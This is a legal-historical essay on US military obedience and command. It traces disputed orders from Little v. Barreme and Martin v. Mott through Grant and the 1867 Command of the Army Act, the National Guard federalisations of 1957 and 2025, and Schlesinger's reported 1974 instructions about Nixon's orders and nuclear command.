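The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the award in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Chief Justice John Marshall thought that Adams, as commander in chief, might well have been able to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law on the subject. But Congress had specifically authorised seizures on the high seas and limited them to ships heading for French ports, which Marshall took to exclude all others. He admitted that the executive's reading of the law was "much better calculated to give it effect", since smugglers could easily evade the law as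 Congress had written it, but he concluded that the order was still unauthorised.

Marshall then had to decide whether the order at least excused the captain. He admitted that he was at first inclined to say yes, because every military system needs obedience and the law generally requires officers to obey. He thought a shipowner injured by an honest officer could take the claim to the government that gave the order. His colleagues persuaded him otherwise, and he concluded that instructions cannot "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass". Little's reasonable suspicion about the ship's nationality did not help him either, because the seizure would have been illegal whatever the nationality.

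According to Barron and Lederman, there is no evidence that anyone in the case, including the executive, argued that Congress lacked the power to limit the president in this way. The decision is therefore good evidence of what people in 1804 took for granted. It is a less certain guide when a president reads the statute correctly but claims a constitutional right to ignore it, because Marshall did not have to answer that argument.

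### Who paid

Congress directed Treasury officials to settle Little's "damages, interest and charges" out of public money in a statute of 17 January 1807, seven years after the seizure and almost three years after the ruling. The statute is among the *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*.

*Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) found that Congress granted this favour fairly routinely to officers of the period who petitioned it to cover what they owed for acts in the line of duty. The courts decided whether the officer had broken the law, and Congress decided whether he or the public should bear the loss. Modern courts often grant officials immunity instead, frequently without deciding whether the conduct was legal. The older arrangement compensated the victim and produced a ruling that later officers could follow.

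Little was still in a hard position. In 1799 he could not count on Congress to pay him, since it had no duty to do so, and under the naval rules of the time, disobeying a superior could be punished by death or a lesser penalty. Adler notes in *Remembering the Significance of the Landmark Case of Little v. Barreme* that Congress did not make clear by statute until 1800 that officers had to obey only lawful commands. Even with that statute, a captain at sea would not have known whether the words "or from" in his orders were lawful, and the chief justice thought the executive's reading was the more practical one.

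If captains had known that Congress would reimburse them for damages, they would have had little financial reason to compare their orders with the statute, but if they had known it would not, many would have refused doubtful orders that were in fact lawful. Uncertain reimbursement gave them some reason to check their orders while making them less likely to refuse lawful ones, though this was probably an accident.

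### The militiaman who refused

A case from the War of 1812 supports the opposite conclusion. In August 1814, at President James Madison's request, the governor of New York ordered part of the state militia into federal service. Private Jacob Mott did not report. A court-martial fined him $96 in 1818, more than three years after the war ended, and a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods to cover the fine. Mott sued to get them back and won in the New York courts.

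The Supreme Court reversed that result in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in an opinion by Justice Joseph Story. An act of 1795 allowed the president to call out the militia if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. Mott objected, among other things, that nobody had shown that such a danger existed, or even that Madison had found one. Story held that the president alone decided whether the danger existed, and that his decision was "conclusive upon all other persons".

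He gave several reasons. An invasion might succeed while soldiers were "scrupulously weighing the evidence". If a general could dispute the president's judgment, so could every private. The evidence might be secret, or might convince a president without meeting a court's standards. If obedience gave no protection, an officer who called out the militia would have to prove the danger to a jury whenever someone sued, which would expose "the best disposed officers to the chances of ruinous litigation", as Little had been exposed.

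Story based the president's discretion on the 1795 act, which let the president call out as many militiamen "as he may judge necessary". He reasoned that when a statute gives someone a power to use on their own opinion of certain facts, that person is the sole judge of whether the facts exist. In his view, the remedies for abuse of the power were elections and the watchfulness of Congress.

This language largely reconciles the two cases. Congress had left the president to decide whether Britain was about to invade New York in 1814, which was a question of fact. But no statute let Adams decide conclusively whether the navy could seize ships leaving French ports, because that was a question about what Congress had authorised. If the 1799 act had allowed the seizure of any ship that the president judged to be trading with France, Little would probably not have been liable. Mott would have had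 a much better argument if Madison had announced that he was calling out the militia to collect customs duties on a stretch of coast where no one was resisting the law and no enemy was in sight.

The reconciliation is less useful to the person who receives the order. Little faced damages for obeying, Mott faced a fine for refusing, and each had to work out in advance which kind of question his order raised. Some orders raise both kinds. A president who declares an "invasion" is finding a fact and also interpreting the word in the statute, and Story did not separate the two. Maurer opens his article on generals in extreme situations with Story's sentence denying subordinate officers any right to review the president's decision. He adds that no modern court has addressed the position of a senior officer who receives an order that looks lawful but may violate constitutional rights.

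### An act about the route of an order

Forty years after *Martin v. Mott*, Congress tried to restrain a president by regulating how his orders reached the army. Andrew Johnson, who became president after Abraham Lincoln's assassination in April 1865, wanted to restore the defeated southern states quickly and on easy terms. The Republican majority in Congress wanted the army to protect the people freed from slavery and to supervise new state governments. On 2 March 1867 Congress passed the first Military Reconstruction Act over Johnson's veto. The act divided most of the South into five districts and put a general in charge of each.

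On the same day, Johnson signed the army's annual budget, *An Act making Appropriations for the Support of the Army*. Its second section, usually called the Command of the Army Act, required the president and the secretary of war to issue all orders on military operations through the General of the Army, Ulysses Grant, who had led the Union armies to victory in the Civil War. Grant's headquarters had to be in Washington, and the president could not remove him, suspend him or send him elsewhere without the Senate's approval unless Grant requested it. An order that bypassed him was "null and void". Any army officer who knowingly passed on or obeyed such an order faced between two and twenty years in prison.

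Congress thus gave subordinates a much easier test than the one Little had faced. An officer only had to know whether an order had come through Grant, not whether the president's policy was legal or what Congress had meant by a preposition. A violation carried a far heavier punishment, but an officer could be guilty only if he knew that the order had bypassed Grant.

When Johnson signed the bill, he protested that the section took away his constitutional functions as commander in chief, but he needed the money for the army. Price (2021), in *Congress's Power over Military Offices*, concludes that he complied with the section in practice.

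When Johnson's attorney general issued an opinion that the district commanders could not dismiss state officials, Grant told them to treat it as advice and suggested they ignore it. In July 1867 Congress confirmed the commanders' power to dismiss officials, gave Grant the same power, and provided that no civil officer's opinion bound them. General Philip Sheridan, who commanded in Louisiana and Texas, then dismissed the governor of Texas.

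Johnson decided to remove Sheridan and had to send the order through Grant. Grant argued against it, warning that the public loved Sheridan, but passed it on. He also instructed Sheridan's successor not to reinstate the officials Sheridan had dismissed, and told Johnson in a letter that he would "emphatically decline" to give up any power Congress had given him. Grant obeyed the president on the choice of district commander, which was still the president's to make, and followed the statute on reinstatement, which Congress had assigned to Grant. The second decision would count as shirking only under a theory that gives the military a single principal.

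### Stanton and the request for a written order

The secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, supported Congress against President Johnson. Another law of March 1867, the Tenure of Office Act, prohibited the president from removing certain officials without the Senate's consent. Whether it protected Stanton was arguable, because it covered cabinet members during the term of the president who had appointed them, and Lincoln had appointed Stanton.

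In August 1867, while the Senate was away, Johnson suspended Stanton and made Grant acting secretary. For five months Grant held both offices through which an order to the army would normally pass. In January 1868 the Senate refused to accept the suspension, and Grant gave up the secretary's office to Stanton. Johnson had wanted the courts to rule on the act. He was furious because he believed Grant had promised to keep the office, or at least to return it in time for him to find someone else who would keep it. Grant denied making the promise.

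Johnson then told Grant in conversation to disregard Stanton's orders unless he knew that they came from the president. Grant asked for the instruction in writing on 24 January and again on 28 January. On 29 January Johnson wrote that Grant was not to obey any War Department order claiming the president's authority unless he knew that the president had authorised it. Grant answered the next day that Stanton had received no notice of any limit on his powers. Until Johnson countermanded those powers, Grant would accept an order that Stanton issued in the president's name as sufficient evidence that the president had approved it.

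Grant's written request made Johnson state exactly what he wanted, and Johnson's written version was narrower than a general command to ignore Stanton. It also ensured that if anyone later accused Grant of helping to defy the Senate, he could show who had told him to. Grant told Johnson in February that he saw the affair as an attempt to involve him in resisting the law while Johnson avoided responsibility for ordering it. Grant's reply of 30 January is harder to defend, because the president had told him whose word to trust and he kept trusting Stanton's. He could point out that Stanton legally held the office and that Johnson had not told Stanton to stop using it. But a commander who says that he doubts a messenger is ordinarily entitled to have his subordinates check with him.

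### General Emory's answer

On 21 February 1868 Johnson dismissed Stanton outright and named Lorenzo Thomas, the army's adjutant general, in his place. Stanton refused to leave and stayed in his office day and night. The next day Johnson sent for General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington, and asked about recent troop movements.

Emory later told the Senate that he had mentioned to Johnson the order publishing the Command of the Army Act to the troops. Johnson read it and objected that it conflicted with the Constitution, which made him commander in chief, and with the terms of Emory's own commission. He asked whether the president could give an order only through the General of the Army. Emory replied that this was how he understood the law. Lawyers he consulted when the order came out had told him that officers were bound by it.

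Johnson did not give Emory an order, so Emory never had to refuse one. But his answer made clear what he would do, and he could have been imprisoned for obeying a direct order from Johnson. He did not claim to know whether the act was constitutional. He had asked for legal advice while nothing urgent depended on it, which few officers in such disputes have had the time or foresight to do.

The House of Representatives impeached Johnson on 24 February, mainly for trying to remove Stanton, and adopted eleven articles of impeachment in the following days. According to Wikipedia's *Command of Army Act*, the ninth accused him of pressing Emory to treat the Command of the Army Act as unconstitutional and take orders from him directly, and the eleventh repeated the charge. Johnson said in his defence that he had wanted information. Price notes that no evidence at the trial showed that Johnson had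 bypassed Grant.

In May the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict on the eleventh article, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Two more articles failed by the same margin, and the Senate ended the trial without voting on the ninth. Stanton then gave up his office. Some of the Republicans who voted to acquit doubted that Congress could require the Senate's consent to a dismissal. In 1926, 58 years after Grant made way for Stanton under the Tenure of Office Act, the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the act had been invalid. No court ruled on the Command of the Army Act, which Congress repealed after Grant became president.

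On 5 March 1869, in Grant's first days as president, the War Department's *General Orders, No. 11* stated that presidential orders to the army would "in general" go through its new commander, William Sherman. It also put the heads of the army's bureaus under him. Grant withdrew much of this within the month. He evidently saw practical merit in sending orders through one officer, but he also wanted to be able to change the arrangement himself.

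### May Congress choose the channel?

House opponents of the 1867 act pointed out a practical danger. If an enemy invaded and the General of the Army opposed responding, the president could not send another general in his place, because every order had to go through the General of the Army, who could not be removed without the Senate's approval. Yoo, who argues for a single commander in war, makes the argument on constitutional grounds. He reads the commander-in-chief clause as guaranteeing the president's power to issue binding orders, and as apparently including the power to promote officers, demote them and assign their duties.

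The executive branch has long taken this side, and its favourite precedent is a dispute over Washington's aqueduct. In 1860 Congress provided $500,000 for the project and named Captain Montgomery Meigs in the act to supervise the spending. President James Buchanan declared that Congress could not have meant to interfere with his right to assign officers to any duty, and treated the provision as only a preference. When Meigs refused to approve certain payments, the secretary of war sent him to command a fort in Florida. The Clinton administration later relied on the episode to argue that Congress could not forbid placing US troops under United Nations command, and the Trump administration cited it against limits on reducing the crews of certain ships.

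Price finds this a weak foundation. Buchanan's objection can be read as applying to laws that name a person, which take away the president's power of appointment, but not to laws that give duties to an office. Meigs was back in charge within five months and refused to pay the bills still outstanding from his absence. Earlier officials had also conceded much more to Congress. In 1815 Secretary of War James Monroe told Congress that providing for command was a matter for legislation, while choosing the commander belonged to the executive. Attorney General William Wirt wrote in 1820 that the president could cancel any subordinate's order, except where Congress had given a function, such as convening a court-martial, directly to an officer.

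President James Polk's diary is especially persuasive evidence that the president's power over military command has limits. During the war with Mexico, Polk despised his senior general, Winfield Scott, and asked Congress to create a higher rank so that he could appoint someone above Scott. Congress refused. Polk complained in private that he was responsible for the war but had to entrust it to a general "in whom I have no confidence". If Polk had believed he could rearrange the command as he liked, he would have had every reason to do so. Price also infers limits on the president from the statutes of both world wars that temporarily let presidents redistribute military duties. That inference is weaker, because a president may accept a statute's support without believing it necessary.

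Price argues that Congress may give military powers to particular offices, and may even restrict the president's power to dismiss the officers who hold them, as long as it leaves another strong means of enforcing lawful orders, such as criminal punishment. On this view, most of the 1867 act was valid. The act gave Grant no right to refuse an order, and when Johnson ordered Sheridan's removal, Grant passed the order on.

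But that outcome depended on Grant's restraint. If Johnson had only been required to send orders through Grant, he could have replaced him, and if Grant had only been protected from dismissal, Johnson could have gone around him. Together, the two restrictions would have let a general who was willing to break the law stop the army. A court-martial could have punished such a general eventually, but hardly in time to meet an invasion. The distinction between the office and the person was also thin, since Congress knew very well that Grant held the office it was protecting and made it almost impossible for Johnson to choose anyone else.

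The case for Congress is therefore strongest when it specifies which office must transmit the president's orders but leaves the president free to replace the officeholder. Yoo's concern about conflicting orders does not count against such a law, since requiring all orders to go through one office should make conflicts rarer. Some recent statutes come close to this. Congress has given authority over certain cyber operations to the president and the secretary of defense jointly. It has also made certain troop withdrawals from South Korea depend on the secretary's certification, a condition that President Trump called unconstitutional when he signed it. A secretary who disagreed could delay the president and make the disagreement public, as Grant did over Sheridan. But the president could dismiss the secretary without the Senate's consent, which Johnson needed to remove Grant.

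## Governors against presidents: the National Guard in 1957 and 2025

General Grant had to answer to the president and Congress at the same time, but a member of the US National Guard is supposed to answer to either the governor or the president, and a written order determines which.

### Three kinds of duty

Guard members on state active duty serve under state law, usually at the state's expense, to deal with events such as floods. The governor commands them, as Schwartz (2025) notes in a report on Oregon.

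Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the federal government pays for Guard duty but the governor stays in command. The National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon office that deals with the state forces, offered Oregon this arrangement on 27 September 2025. Its *Request for Oregon National Guard Federal Protection Mission* (2025) promised the state's adjutant general, who runs the Guard for the governor, money for up to 200 members to protect federal staff and buildings "in a non-federalized status under your command and control". Governors can decline this kind of duty, and Oregon's governor did.

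Federal service under Title 10 puts Guard troops under the president's command. When Oregon soldiers entered federal service, the State of Oregon's *Media queries regarding the Portland Force Protection Mission* said that the soldiers now worked under "a separate chain of command" and referred reporters' questions to the Pentagon. The Uniform Code of Military Justice covers Guard members only while they are in federal service, and their state's military law applies at other times.

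Guard members swear to obey both the president and the governor. They can keep this promise even when the two disagree, because only one can command them at a time. To know whom to obey, they need to know their duty status, but they don't have to judge whose policy is better.

### Little Rock

In September 1957 a federal court order required Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, to admit nine Black students. Governor Orval Faubus posted the state's National Guard at the school, and on 4 September the soldiers turned the students away. Faubus withdrew the soldiers on 20 September, after a federal judge ordered him to stop obstructing the students. Three days later the students got in, but police had to take them home because a crowd was threatening them.

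President Eisenhower responded on 24 September by placing the Arkansas Guard under federal control. His order, reproduced in Milestone Documents' *Executive Order 10730*, called up the units "for an indefinite period and until relieved by appropriate orders" and directed the defense secretary to enforce the court's orders. According to an Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson, 9,900 guardsmen passed from state to Army control. Eisenhower also sent 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division, according to the National Archives' *Executive Order 10730*. The students attended their first full day on 25 September under military protection, and the Guard, which had kept them out three weeks earlier, now had orders to protect them.

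No Arkansas unit appears to have disobeyed. Eisenhower had not been sure that the Guard would be loyal, according to Shmoop's study guide *Executive Order 10730*. It is hard to tell whether the guardsmen obeyed in the first days out of respect for the law or because a thousand regular soldiers were present. Their conduct later in the autumn is better evidence, because the paratroopers gradually left and by December a smaller number of guardsmen had taken over security at the school.

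The guardsmen also had an easier legal position than their successors would have in 2025. Eisenhower was enforcing a court order, and he relied on the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes that let a president use troops against resistance to federal law. Because the president and the judges agreed, no court was going to rule that Faubus still commanded the units.

### California, June 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration used section 12406 of Title 10 rather than the Insurrection Act. The section lets the president call the Guard into federal service if there is an invasion or rebellion, if there is a danger of either, or if the president "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". It requires such orders to go through the governors.

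Immigration agents began raids across Los Angeles on 6 June, and protests followed, some of them unruly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts what happened next. On 7 June Trump invoked section 12406 in a memorandum that mentioned neither Los Angeles nor California. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called up 2,000 members of the California Guard that day and another 2,000 two days later. Troops were in the city by 8 June. California sued on 9 June, and on 12 June Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the statute's conditions had not been met.

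The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's ruling, so the troops stayed under federal command. The government had argued that judges could not review the president's decision. The appeals court disagreed, but limited its review to whether the decision was a "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'", according to extracts published by Reason (2025). The judges presented this test as consistent with *Martin v. Mott*. In effect, they still held soldiers to Justice Story's rule that the president's decision is final, but allowed courts to review it narrowly.

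California also objected that Hegseth had bypassed Governor Gavin Newsom by sending the order to the state's adjutant general, who may issue orders in the governor's name. Angry Bear's *Calling Out the the National Guard for California* (2025) quotes the Ninth Circuit judges as saying that this "likely satisfied" the requirement to go through the governor. Their reading of section 12406 gives a governor hardly any chance to delay the president's orders, whereas in 1867 Congress required such orders to go through Grant so that he would have a real chance to delay them.

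The call-up outlasted the protests. Hegseth reduced the force to about 300 at the end of July, but on 5 August, the day before the first call-up expired, a new order kept those 300 in service for another 90 days. In October he extended their service to February 2026. The government's lawyers told Breyer that once a first call-up was valid, no court could ever review an extension. Breyer rejected this argument on 10 December, objecting that it would let a president create "a perpetual police force comprised of state troops". He was right about the consequence, because if courts could examine only the first order, a governor might lose troops for years over an emergency that had lasted a week.

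### Oregon and an order at 3:40 in the afternoon

The Pentagon gave Oregon twelve hours to accept the Title 32 offer. That evening the adjutant general, Brigadier General Alan Gronewold, replied that Governor Tina Kotek did not think a mobilisation necessary and "does not agree to Title 32 mobilization", OPB (2025) reported. The next morning, 28 September, Hegseth federalised 200 of Gronewold's soldiers for 60 days. This time, according to Task & Purpose, he addressed the memorandum to the adjutant general through the governor. Oregon sued the same day.

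Before his troops left his command, Gronewold wrote to them acknowledging that some would have strong feelings about the mission. He told them that their oath "doesn't come with an asterisk" for missions they disliked, and that they would execute lawful orders. NewsNation's *Oregon general's comments raise eyebrows a week later* reports that he also vowed, in testimony to state legislators, to protect protesters in Portland. He could no longer ensure this, because the soldiers now answered to Northern Command, the combatant command for North America. He had passed on the governor's refusal while she had the right to refuse, and he prepared his soldiers to obey once she no longer had that right. His reference to "lawful" orders left open whether the call-up itself was valid, but he did not try to decide that for them.

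On Saturday 4 October, nine Oregon military police arrived at the immigration building in Portland at 11:35 am. At 3:28 pm a colonel emailed that their shift would end at midnight. Twelve minutes later Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, barred the government from federalising or deploying the Oregon Guard. The soldiers stayed for hours after the order. This came out at the trial on 29 October, where Immergut told the government's lawyer, "We'll talk later about whether that's contempt" (Wilson and Brynelson, 2025, *National Guard troops briefly deployed to Portland despite judge's order*). According to KTVZ, one government lawyer said the soldiers had remained until two in the morning and another said midnight.

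A federal injunction binds the officials named in the lawsuit and anyone who acts for them and actually knows about it. Military police who had heard nothing from their superiors had no reason to abandon their post, and could have been punished for leaving it. A soldier who had read news of the ruling on a phone would have been in a more awkward position. The main responsibility probably lay with the officials and commanders who had to turn the judge's ruling into an instruction for the nine soldiers to leave.

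On 5 October the administration then sent Portland 200 federalised members of the California Guard, whom the previous day's order did not cover. It also called up 400 members of the Texas Guard for Portland and other cities. The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek, Attorney General Rayfield, Mayor Wilson Denounce Unauthorized Troop Deployment* complained that 101 Californians had landed overnight without any official notice to the state government. At an evening hearing, Immergut asked, "Aren't defendants simply circumventing my order?", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal judge temporarily blocks Trump administration from sending National Guard troops* (2025). She then barred the deployment to Oregon of Guard troops from any state.

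The government appealed against Immergut's first order but not the second. A Ninth Circuit panel suspended the first order by two votes to one on 20 October, but the second still kept the troops off the streets. Eight days later the court set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges.

Kotek wrote to Northern Command "directing" it to send everyone home. A governor has no authority over Northern Command, and about 400 soldiers from the two states kept waiting at two camps in Oregon. After a three-day trial, Immergut ruled on 7 November that Trump had no lawful basis for the call-up, even with great deference to his judgment. Portland police had made no arrests at the protests between late June and late September. Ten days after the ruling, according to KQEN News Radio's *Governor Kotek Again Calls for End to National Guard Deployment* (2025),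 Kotek disclosed that Northern Command had told the Oregon Guard to release 100 of its soldiers and extend the service of the other 100. The instruction to extend was oral. Northern Command did not announce the release of the remaining soldiers until 6 January 2026.

### Illinois and the meaning of "regular forces"

Hegseth called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October 2025, over the governor's objection, and planned to send Texas Guard members to Chicago as well. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October. The Seventh Circuit, the regional appeals court, agreed that the facts did not justify it, but let the president keep the troops in federal service as long as he did not deploy them, the ACLU noted. Soldiers therefore did not have to change commanders each time a court ruled, but the governor could not use them either.

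On 23 December the Supreme Court voted six to three not to let the deployment go ahead. The decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government read the phrase as civilian law enforcement, which would let the president call up the Guard whenever immigration officers could not cope. The majority thought it probably meant the regular military, a reading the law professor Marty Lederman had proposed in a brief, according to Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort*. If so, a president may call up the Guard under this clause only where the regular military has legal authority to execute the laws but is unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act generally prohibits soldiers from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and the government had not shown that anything allowed it in Chicago.

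The justices decided the case by interpreting the statute, without judging how dangerous Chicago was. Their approach was closer to *Little v. Barreme* than to *Martin v. Mott*. The ruling left the president free to claim a rebellion or to invoke the Insurrection Act, as Eisenhower had.

Trump announced on 31 December that he was giving up the deployments for now. The administration then dropped its Oregon appeals, which the Ninth Circuit dismissed on 17 February 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops*. That left Immergut's permanent injunction in force. The Supreme Court's order in the Illinois case was only preliminary, and *Supreme Court Blocks A National Guard Deployment To Illinois* (2025) explains that the order let the lawsuit continue in the lower courts.

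On 23 October 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the injunction against the June 2025 call-up of the California National Guard. According to a statement from Newsom's office, published in Newsroom America's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), the panel held that the claim of a "rebellion" in Los Angeles was not even a colourable assessment. The president lost under the same lenient test that had helped him sixteen months earlier. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes the ruling as a limit on emergency powers but concedes that it has little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier.

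In a statement in the Oregon case (Ninth Circuit, 2025), one appeals judge wanted a stricter test and urged colleagues to reconsider deferring to a president who sends the Guard into a state that objects. The judge linked the militia power to the part of the Constitution that promises states protection against domestic violence when they ask for it. If courts accepted this argument, a governor's refusal would count for much more.

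### Who decides before the court does

The switch between commanders prevented the worst outcome, in which part of a state's Guard follows the governor and part follows the president. No such split is known to have happened in 1957 or 2025. But if a call-up is invalid, the governor never lost command, and the soldiers have been taking orders from a president who had no right to give them.

A soldier who ignores a federal call-up and reports to the governor has probably committed an offence under the Uniform Code if the call-up is valid. If it is invalid, the soldier can argue that the code never applied. Judges disagreed about the California call-up for more than a year, and a private with one evening to decide could hardly have done better. This is a strong reason to obey the call-up until a court rules, whatever one thinks of the wider arguments about refusing disputed orders.

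If troops obey while courts decide whether a call-up is legal, the president gets whatever the troops can accomplish before a court stops them. Troops had been in Los Angeles for four days when the first court ruled, and nearly all of them had gone home long before the appeals court found the call-up probably illegal. Courts acted faster in Chicago, where they blocked the deployment within five days of the call-up, and in Portland, where they prevented almost all of it.

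Congress could reduce the advantage of moving first by making the Seventh Circuit's compromise a general rule. When a governor objects, troops would enter federal service at once but could not deploy until a judge had held a quick hearing, except in an invasion. A real emergency may require troops before a judge can hold a hearing, but at Little Rock the soldiers who restored order at the school on the first morning were mainly paratroopers, whom Eisenhower already commanded.

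## Washington, August 1974: a defense secretary between Nixon and the forces

Judges needed days or months to rule on the National Guard call-ups of 2025, but crews can carry out a president's order to fire nuclear weapons within minutes, too quickly for a court to rule. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that Nixon might misuse the armed forces. He later said that he had told the military not to act on certain White House orders without him.

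### How a nuclear order travels

Only the president may order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the procedure has been much the same since the 1960s. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase containing the strike options. The president would normally consult the defense secretary and senior officers, but does not have to consult them or follow their advice. To give the order, the president contacts a military command center, usually the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. The center then sends the missile, submarine and bomber crews a short coded message that specifies the plan and the time and includes codes showing that the order is genuine. The crews compare these with codes locked in their safes, and at least two people must confirm the match and act together to launch.

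These checks can stop an impostor or a rogue officer, but nobody in the sequence is responsible for judging whether the order is wise, and no second official can veto it. According to Garrett Graff's history of Watergate, excerpted in Axios' *First look* (2022), "no formal systems" existed in 1974 to prevent a president from launching alone. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a missile officer in training, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

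Feaver called the underlying problem in designing nuclear command the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Most safeguards that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code from Washington stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal one if an attack destroys Washington before anyone sends the code. Requiring a second official's consent creates a similar risk. If aides could reach that official in time only nine times out of ten, one order in ten would fail even if the official always agreed.

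In the US system, an authorised order is one the president has given. The "never" requirement therefore protects against accidents, theft and mutiny, but not against the president.

### Nixon's last months

Time magazine repeats a story that Nixon alarmed Schlesinger and others by remarking that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. Nixon believed that seeming slightly mad helped American diplomacy, so the remark may have been a pose. Even so, Senator Alan Cranston reportedly warned Schlesinger about the danger of "a berserk President".

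Senior officers disagreed about what Nixon intended. He met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services and their chairman, on 22 December 1973. Walter Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1973–1976* (2015) reports that Admiral Elmo Zumwalt of the Navy thought Nixon was finding out whether the military would support "fascist" courses of action. Zumwalt asked General Creighton Abrams of the Army whether he had the same impression, but Abrams refused to talk about it. The chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, noted four days later that he had not seen Nixon so relaxed in a long time.

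It was also unclear whether an order from the White House came from the president. Henry Kissinger, not Nixon, authorised a nuclear alert during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the concluding chapter of the Pentagon's official history of the period, *The Decline of Détente* (Christenson, Crain and Hunt, 2024). Kissinger was then both secretary of state and national security adviser. Earlier that year, according to the opening chapter, *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, he had told Schlesinger's predecessor, Elliot Richardson, to treat his requests as the president's. Nixon and Kissinger also bypassed the defense secretary by dealing directly with Moorer.

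Joseph Laitin had worked in public affairs in Lyndon Johnson's White House. In the spring of 1974, according to a later account by the reporter Seymour Hersh, he asked Schlesinger whether a president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons without the defense secretary's knowledge. He also asked whose orders the forces would obey if Nixon defied the Supreme Court and called troops to Washington.

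Hersh published his reconstruction in The Atlantic in 1983. According to the summary in UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983), about two weeks before Nixon resigned, Schlesinger asked General George Brown to promise that neither he nor the other chiefs would respond to a White House order to use military force without immediately informing Schlesinger. Brown had succeeded Moorer as chairman less than a month earlier. He told the other chiefs about the request. One of them, whom Hersh did not name, recalled that they "sat around looking at our fingernails" in shock. If they agreed on anything, he said, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued".

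Schlesinger also looked into which troops could reach the White House first. The Marines had by far the strongest presence near Washington, and he distrusted their commandant, General Robert Cushman. Cushman had been Nixon's national security assistant in the 1950s. According to Hersh, he later ordered the CIA, as its deputy director, to support illegal operations by members of the White House "plumbers" team. Schlesinger found out how quickly the 82nd Airborne Division could come from North Carolina as a counterweight. Asking about this broke no rule, and nobody has claimed that he ordered the division to Washington without the president's approval, which would have been far more serious than anything he asked of Brown.

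Nixon resigned on 9 August, and Gerald Ford became president without any troops moving.

### Which orders did Schlesinger mean?

The story reached the newspapers within two weeks. On 22 August The Washington Post reported that Schlesinger and the chiefs had watched for orders "outside the normal chain of command", according to The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* (2017). The New York Times followed on 25 August, citing a senior Pentagon official who said Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to block the "constitutional process". The official called the concern hypothetical. The passages of the article that Time quotes mention neither nuclear weapons nor any role for Kissinger.

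Schlesinger gave Pentagon historians a similar account in 1991, saying his instruction covered "any order from the White House that came in other than through me". The military was to send such an order to him and not act on it. The promise Hersh described was less strict, since the chiefs only had to inform Schlesinger before they responded. The official history is inconsistent about how far the instruction went. Its opening chapter quotes the 1991 interview, but its conclusion describes a scheme to have any orders from Nixon or the White House "vetted and potentially canceled" by Schlesinger. That scheme would have given him a veto over the president, which he did not claim in the interview.

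Later accounts focus on nuclear weapons. According to Time, Schlesinger reportedly wanted certain orders, "especially those related to nuclear arms", cleared by himself or Kissinger. Graff likewise writes that commanders were to check any nuclear launch order with one of the two men. His new evidence comes from an anonymous soldier who served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria and remembered seeing a message from Schlesinger, which the soldier paraphrased as "No troops shall be deployed unless co-signed by Dr. Henry Kissinger". A restriction on deploying troops does not obviously cover launching missiles.

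Kissinger's part is also doubtful because he and Schlesinger were bitter rivals. In June 1974 Schlesinger had ordered his staff to accept no guidance from the State Department "on any subject". Schlesinger might have set aside his dislike in an emergency, since Kissinger was the most powerful official left in the administration. But it would have been odd for him to give a rival control over troop movements when his own signature would have been enough.

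Taken literally, even the narrow instruction of 1991 would have covered a nuclear order. A president can send one to the command centre without going through the defense secretary, so it would have "come in other than through" Schlesinger. There is no good evidence that he or Brown worked out what this meant for the officers on duty at the centre.

### Documents and recollections

The Watergate historian Stanley Kutler rejected the whole story after Schlesinger's death. In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, he argued that it came from Schlesinger alone and that no document supported it. He had found three messages to commanders. In the first, sent on 8 August, Brown urged them to be more vigilant but, in Kutler's paraphrase, not to be eager to implement the order, a phrase Kutler could not explain. The other two went out the next day over Schlesinger's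 name. One conveyed Ford's thanks to the department, and the other pledged the department's loyalty to Ford. Neither contained any hint of a plan to stop a coup.

Much of the evidence leads back to Schlesinger, as Kutler rightly observed. Ford learned that the newspaper reports came from remarks Schlesinger had made at a press lunch, so the reports of August 1974 and the interview of 1991 cannot confirm each other. The official history's opening chapter cites Ford's memoir, the 1991 interview and an earlier Pentagon study by Poole for the episode. Poole's study, also called *The Decline of Détente* (2015), treated the matter as rumour and noted that Ford had been assured that no such measures were taken.

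The officers Kutler interviewed are less helpful to his case. Moorer called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous", and General Bruce Palmer, who led the Readiness Command in Florida, found it insulting. But they were reacting to the message of 9 August, which promised loyalty to Ford, and Moorer had retired before Schlesinger's reported talk with Brown. Neither was well placed to say what Schlesinger had privately asked of the chiefs in July. Kutler also did not address the account of the unnamed chief in Hersh's article, who remembered Brown passing on the request.

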